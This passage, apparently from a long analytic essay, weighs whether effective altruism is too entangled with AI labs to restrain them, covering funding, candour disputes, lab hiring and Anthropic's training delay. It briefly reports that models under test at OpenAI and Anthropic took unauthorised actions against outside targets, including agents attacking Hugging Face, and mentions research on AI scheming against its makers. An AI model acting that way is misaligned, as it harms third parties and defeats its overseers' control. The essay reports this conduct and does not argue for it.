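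Habryka blamed Moskovitz's reputation and involvement in Democratic politics, which in his view made Open Philanthropy unwilling to support anything that looked right of centre. If he is right, dependence on a single donor did narrow what people could say about AI policy, but the pressure came from the donor's politics and had little to do with the labs.

The timing also fits poorly with Anthropic as the explanation. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had funded nearly everyone on Habryka's list, directly or indirectly, and it narrowed its funding later. Another commenter connected the change to Karnofsky's departure. If his marriage had made Open Philanthropy cautious, it should have become bolder after he left.

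Open Philanthropy has also funded people who opposed the labs. In 2024 one of its grantees, the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored SB 1047 through its political arm. The California bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The group's support for the bill is evidence against the claim that the whole movement avoids offending the labs. It is weaker evidence that the movement is willing to offend Anthropic, which asked for changes, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

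### Bensinger and Alexander on candour

In 2026 Bensinger reopened the argument on social media. Asked what EA had done badly on AI risk, he said it had been an early source of money and staff for two leading labs, and he criticized a habit of calculating how each statement would be received instead of reporting one's honest impressions. In a clarification, he said that much of the part of EA that works on extinction risk functions in practice as a "talent pipeline for Anthropic". He still thought there was about a 55 percent chance that EA's overall effect on AI risk had been good.

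Vaughan's remark of 4 August was about silence. Bensinger also objects to reassurance, because he thinks Anthropic and people around Open Philanthropy make an emergency sound like ordinary business. The pipeline into the labs adds an incentive that doesn't depend on fear, since a training programme that measures its success by how many graduates it places at labs would hurt its own results by telling them not to go.

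Scott Alexander replied that, apart from Bankman-Fried, he had not seen effective altruists lie or hide their views much. He pointed out that Karnofsky had put the chance of doom at 50 percent and called the situation terrifying, and that Dario Amodei had given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". He granted that Open Philanthropy phrased things carefully, but he thought Bensinger's side was undermining other safety advocates while Altman kept building AGI.

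Bensinger answered that a few alarming quotations prove little. He wanted to judge the average statement from Anthropic or its chief executive, giving more weight to those the company tries hardest to publicise. Amodei had given the 25 percent figure when asked on stage, and few outsiders would understand from "really, really badly" that many people might die. Someone could apply Bensinger's standard by collecting a year of a lab's statements, weighting them by audience, and asking ordinary readers how much danger they convey. Neither man offered such an analysis, so Alexander showed only that candid statements exist, and Bensinger relied on his impression of the rest.

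Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research and talks regularly to the people in question, thought Bensinger had treated two groups as one. He said Anthropic's leaders really were optimistic. He believed that Amodei put the risk of catastrophe from AI pursuing the wrong goals below 5 percent, and he considered that view very bad. He said the researchers who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy were more worried and had never pressed him to play down his own concerns.

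If Shlegeris is right, the two groups still disagreed after years of friendship and shared funding, which weakens the case that such ties shape belief. His evidence comes from inside the circle whose independence is in question, though few outsiders could know as much. Bensinger partly backed down, apologising for seeming to condemn Open Philanthropy's staff as a whole and accepting that many held reasonable views, but he kept his criticism of Anthropic and still called the OpenAI grant a disaster.

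*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, reaches a stronger conclusion than Vaughan's threads, in which Vaughan asked effective altruists to find their courage. Williams argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the industry and too willing to let AI systems inherit the future, and wants humanists to lead instead.

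The complaint about handing over the future concerns values, and it needs separate evidence. Someone who sincerely thinks AI systems would be worthy successors to humanity might oppose a ban without owning shares or knowing anyone at a lab, so cutting ties to the industry would not change that person's position.

### The accusation that EA drives a slowdown

Other critics accused EA of trying to restrict the labs rather than protecting them. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom", and that critics of the administration called this a distraction from growing public concern. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its members to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard.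 Sankar is a senior executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to governments, so he too has a commercial interest in the dispute.

Coxon's resignation became part of this argument. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that Coxon had belonged to an organised ideological group before joining OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the announcement was part of the group's media strategy. Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, nevertheless thought Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. A warning can be sincere even if its publicity was planned, and the fact that allies helped an employee speak out is not evidence that a lab controls those allies.

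This accusation does not refute Vaughan's, because a movement can influence AI policy without being independent of the labs. A group can campaign effectively for slower AI and still go easy on the one lab where its friends work. It can also favour rules that its preferred lab is ready to accept and that would hurt that lab's rivals more. Sankar wrote that EA's ideas and money run through institutions that want to build AI as well as those that want to govern it. Williams objects to much the same overlap but draws the opposite conclusion.

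EA also does not act as a single body. Karnofsky joined Anthropic and Coxon left it, so each critic can cite whichever example supports their charge.

A more informative test is a policy that Anthropic wants but that others worried about AI think is bad. One example is the federal AI bill that Anthropic drafted, which leaked in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who often praises the company, judged that the bill would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. His verdict shows that sympathy for Anthropic need not prevent criticism of its lobbying. Equally blunt public criticism from Coefficient Giving, or from a nonprofit hoping for donations from Anthropic's founders, would be better evidence of independence, because they have more to lose.

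## Whether people worried about AI should work with the labs

If building AGI is reckless, as Vaughan argued, people who fear it should treat the work as wrong and say so in public. A stronger view is that they shouldn't work inside a lab, even on safety. Someone can accept the first view without the second, just as a doctor can think a prison should close and still treat the inmates until it does.

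Some lab employees already speak plainly about the danger. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). But he didn't condemn Anthropic for adding to the danger.

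### Scott Alexander's case against a break

In August 2022, two months after Vaughan's first threads, Scott Alexander addressed the question on Astral Codex Ten without naming Vaughan. He asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one happy "fossil fuel community" that went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety was like this because two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest AI developers. Readers often asked him why people worried about AI didn't act more like environmentalists, by disapproving of friends who took jobs advancing AI capabilities and pressing for burdensome regulation.

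The comparison assumes that opposing a product and making it safe are separate jobs, as they mostly are with oil. The labs would probably prefer a comparison with aircraft makers, who both build planes and keep them from crashing. Alexander found the aircraft comparison only superficially plausible, because many safety researchers think that nobody yet knows how to align AI and that delay is the best hope.

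Dario Amodei has since argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that delay would have achieved little at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He likened the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about laboratory research, but legislators could have used the extra years too, and a slowdown then would have postponed the models that now alarm him.

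Alexander then turned to the labs' history. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and Alexander speculated that DeepMind had hoped to gather the best researchers under cautious leaders who could check their work without hurrying. OpenAI couldn't offer that defence, because its creation probably started a race with DeepMind. Safety researchers from OpenAI then founded Anthropic. This history counts in the labs' favour only if the founders' worries still influence what the companies do, and Alexander had doubts about that. Google was taking away DeepMind's autonomy, and he thought it was probably only a matter of time before Anthropic built the kind of thing it had warned about.

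Alexander then argued that a shame campaign would most hurt the companies capable of feeling shame. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, or their employees quit, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. Regulation could slow every American company, but then China might reach it in 2048. Alexander admitted that he had made up these dates. He also recognized that a longer delay, say from 2030 to 2060, could transform alignment research and change the answer.

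The safety movement would also lose the labs' help if it broke with them. The labs funded safety teams, let them study the newest models, and were willing to discuss stopgaps such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Most AI researchers elsewhere were neutral or friendly towards safety, and Alexander feared that a break would lead them to see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He called the case for turning against the labs "pretty slim".

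### The race as it stands in 2026

Alexander's gaps of four and eight years now look far too long. According to Amodei, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Such short gaps support Alexander's warning that a lab that stops alone soon loses its lead and gives the world little extra time. They also reduce the value of keeping a careful lab in the lead. Alexander had hoped for a team far enough ahead to study safety at its own pace, but a lab with a three-month lead can pause for only three months before a rival catches up.

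His claim that pressure affects only the conscientious labs has held up less well. On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI had publicly agreed, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Alexander's example of a company that cared less was Facebook's parent, now called Meta, but its chief scientist was among the 1,386 lab employees who signed the July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

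Agreeing in public is easy, though, and the signatories wrote that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. That summer, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions against outside targets. In the most serious incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both labs took steps to pause training while they investigated, but OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

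Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the employees' statement. If they were right, staff pressure slowed two competitors at about the same time, and neither gained much on the other. Alexander had expected the companies just behind the careful labs to take the lead if those labs slowed down together, and a pause at two labs does not slow those companies.

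The harms Alexander feared from opposing the labs also look smaller now. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators much the same access to its work as employees have, so studying a lab closely no longer requires a job there. It still requires the lab's consent, which gives evaluators a reason to stay on reasonable terms with it. Criticism also seems less likely to alienate AI researchers, since much of the sharpest criticism in 2026 has come from them. But they spoke up after alarming incidents, and a campaign by outsiders in 2022 might have met the hostility Alexander expected.

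### The dispute over lab jobs

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA, runs a job board, so it had to decide whether to send people to the labs. In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, wrote to its staff about listings at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ellen argued that OpenAI had pushed Google and others into a race and that Anthropic seemed to be following the same path. 80,000 Hours described the jobs on its board as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems and did not warn applicants about this history. Some of the jobs had little to do with safety, including IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic. Ellen also thought that labs could use their safety staff to look responsible, avoid stricter rules and attract more idealistic engineers.

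80,000 Hours removed one software engineering job at OpenAI because it looked closer to capabilities work than it had in the original advertisement. Ellen found this inadequate and published the complaint roughly nine months later. In February 2024, 80,000 Hours replied that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, even in roles outside safety. Its published advice said that people at successful labs learn a great deal and gain impressive credentials and contacts. It also restored the links it had accidentally removed, which led from the job listings to its article about working at an AI lab.

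The weakest part of this defence is the argument that working at a lab builds skills and contacts. The same is true of almost any successful company, and an engineer who spends years learning at a lab also improves its products during that time.

Later in 2024, after many safety researchers had left OpenAI, other critics asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI jobs. The head of the job board had lost confidence that OpenAI would put existential safety first, but still listed security and direct safety jobs there, arguing that even a reckless lab should keep its models from leaking to competitors and that listing a job didn't mean endorsing the employer. Critics answered that job-seekers would see a listing as an endorsement anyway. One estimated a 55 percent chance that an OpenAI "safety" job had much to do with existential risk, and about a 25 percent chance that it did more good than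 harm.

The stricter rule was specific to OpenAI, and 80,000 Hours kept its general view that a person can do good work at an organisation whose mission is wrong. That view is easiest to defend for security staff, who can protect a model from theft without making it more capable, and harder for safety researchers whose methods also make a model easier to sell.

One participant told Ellen that safety staff could be useful even without much power, because they could influence colleagues over lunch and report reckless behaviour. Ellen replied that everything depended on whether any of them would blow the whistle.

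### Reasons to join

Holden Karnofsky gave a fuller defence of lab work in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee whose family had a large stake in the company, argued that a competitive lab can reduce risk in ways that outsiders can't. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, try out policies that regulators might later require of everyone, and study its own models to learn what advanced AI can do.

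Critics often answer that such a lab makes everyone else hurry. Karnofsky thinks they wrongly imagine a group of companies that would all like to slow down but don't trust one another to do so. He thinks too many of the people building AI don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and would be delighted if Anthropic left. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. He would welcome the extra time, but thinks the world would be worse off overall.

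The September 2026 endorsements weaken this argument, unless the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind didn't mean what they said and Karnofsky was right about his rivals. If they were sincere, several major labs would accept a slowdown that bound them all, which he denied. His estimate that the departure of worried staff would slow AI slightly also assumes that other companies could replace them fairly easily. The forum commenter who thought EA-minded employees had brought advanced AI forward by six months or more would expect their departure to matter a good deal.

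Amodei calls his theory the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says Anthropic uses its responsible practices to recruit people, then asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says this makes those companies more interested in the same practices. He concedes that this works best for the leading lab, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also draws others into a race to superintelligence, and that its best practices are still badly inadequate.

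A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the disagreement with a hypothetical in which things go well 80 percent of the time if Anthropic builds powerful AI first and 60 percent if a rival does. That 20-point advantage makes stopping alone look like a bad bet, but it matters only if Anthropic wins. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of winning, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome by about 7 points. Safety methods that rivals copy would add to this gain, while any extra danger from making the whole field hurry would reduce it. If that danger outweighs the gain, Anthropic should stop even though it is the most careful lab.

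Karnofsky's former colleague Joe Carlsmith announced a similar move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He had led a team that studied how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, and had written reports on AI systems that seek power or scheme against their makers. At Anthropic he would help design the character of its model, Claude. People outside the company can suggest how Claude should behave but can't train it to behave that way.

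Carlsmith's move to Anthropic also weakened outside scrutiny, because he could no longer write about the company's risks as an outsider. His team at Open Philanthropy had tried to explain its views on AI in enough detail that a thoughtful reader who didn't trust the organisation could find the mistakes. He showed his announcement to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he said he was speaking only for himself.

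### Reasons to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, addressed the researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he admitted that he had long played down the danger because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He accepted that lab staff have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources. But he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected each company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally.

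Bengio offered the labs' safety staff an alternative in LawZero, a non-profit he had founded to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. This answers the worry that people who leave will have no resources, though he was also recruiting for his own organisation. He didn't show that the labs would become more dangerous if their safety staff stayed, or less dangerous if they left. A researcher whose replacement would care less about safety has a stronger reason to stay than one whose work mainly helps the company sell its models.

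Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is better evidence against capabilities work than against safety work. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a statement reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he said many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had grasped it, but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to win the race themselves. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and thought agreements between US labs had become more achievable. He asked other researchers whether they should carry on quietly or call for different conditions, which they could do without resigning.

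Joe Benton is a closer test of the stronger view, because he left Anthropic's safety team. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he described former colleagues who felt trapped because they thought less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He was joining METR, the outside evaluator, because he doubted that governments would restrain the labs while the public couldn't see what happened inside them. Benton did not ask the rest of the safety team to follow. METR's evaluators will also need people inside the labs who understand the systems and will answer questions candidly.

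These departures and the public statements by Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, partly meet Ellen's test. They also suggest that people who leave and people who stay can reinforce each other. Two senior people who still worked at Anthropic confirmed part of what Coxon had said, when reporters could otherwise have treated him as one more disillusioned former employee.

### Anthropic's training delay

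On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety-related projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, the company promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training.

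Only a company about to train a frontier model can postpone that training, which supports Karnofsky's argument. The delay is also public, unlike most of what he may have achieved on OpenAI's board. But it isn't clear that safety staff caused it, because internal pressure, outside criticism and fear of a worse incident all favored a delay. Amodei had first called for a slowdown the same week Coxon resigned, citing the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors. The employees' statement may have influenced him too, though he signed it himself.

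The delay probably gains very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Most of the progress continues during the six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. But the forum commenter's lowest guess for how far EA-minded staff had sped up AI, six months, is about 60 times as long. Both figures are uncertain and they concern different labs, but only an enormous error would close that gap.

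The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic repeats it for each new model. Lifland's group estimated that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two.

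Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the slowdown Amodei offered to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. Amodei still rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland's group wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

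Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake delay, which is an argument for having people who worry about AI on staff. If Amodei's Race to the Top theory is right, rival labs should adopt waiting periods of their own before any law requires them to, and outsiders can check whether they do.
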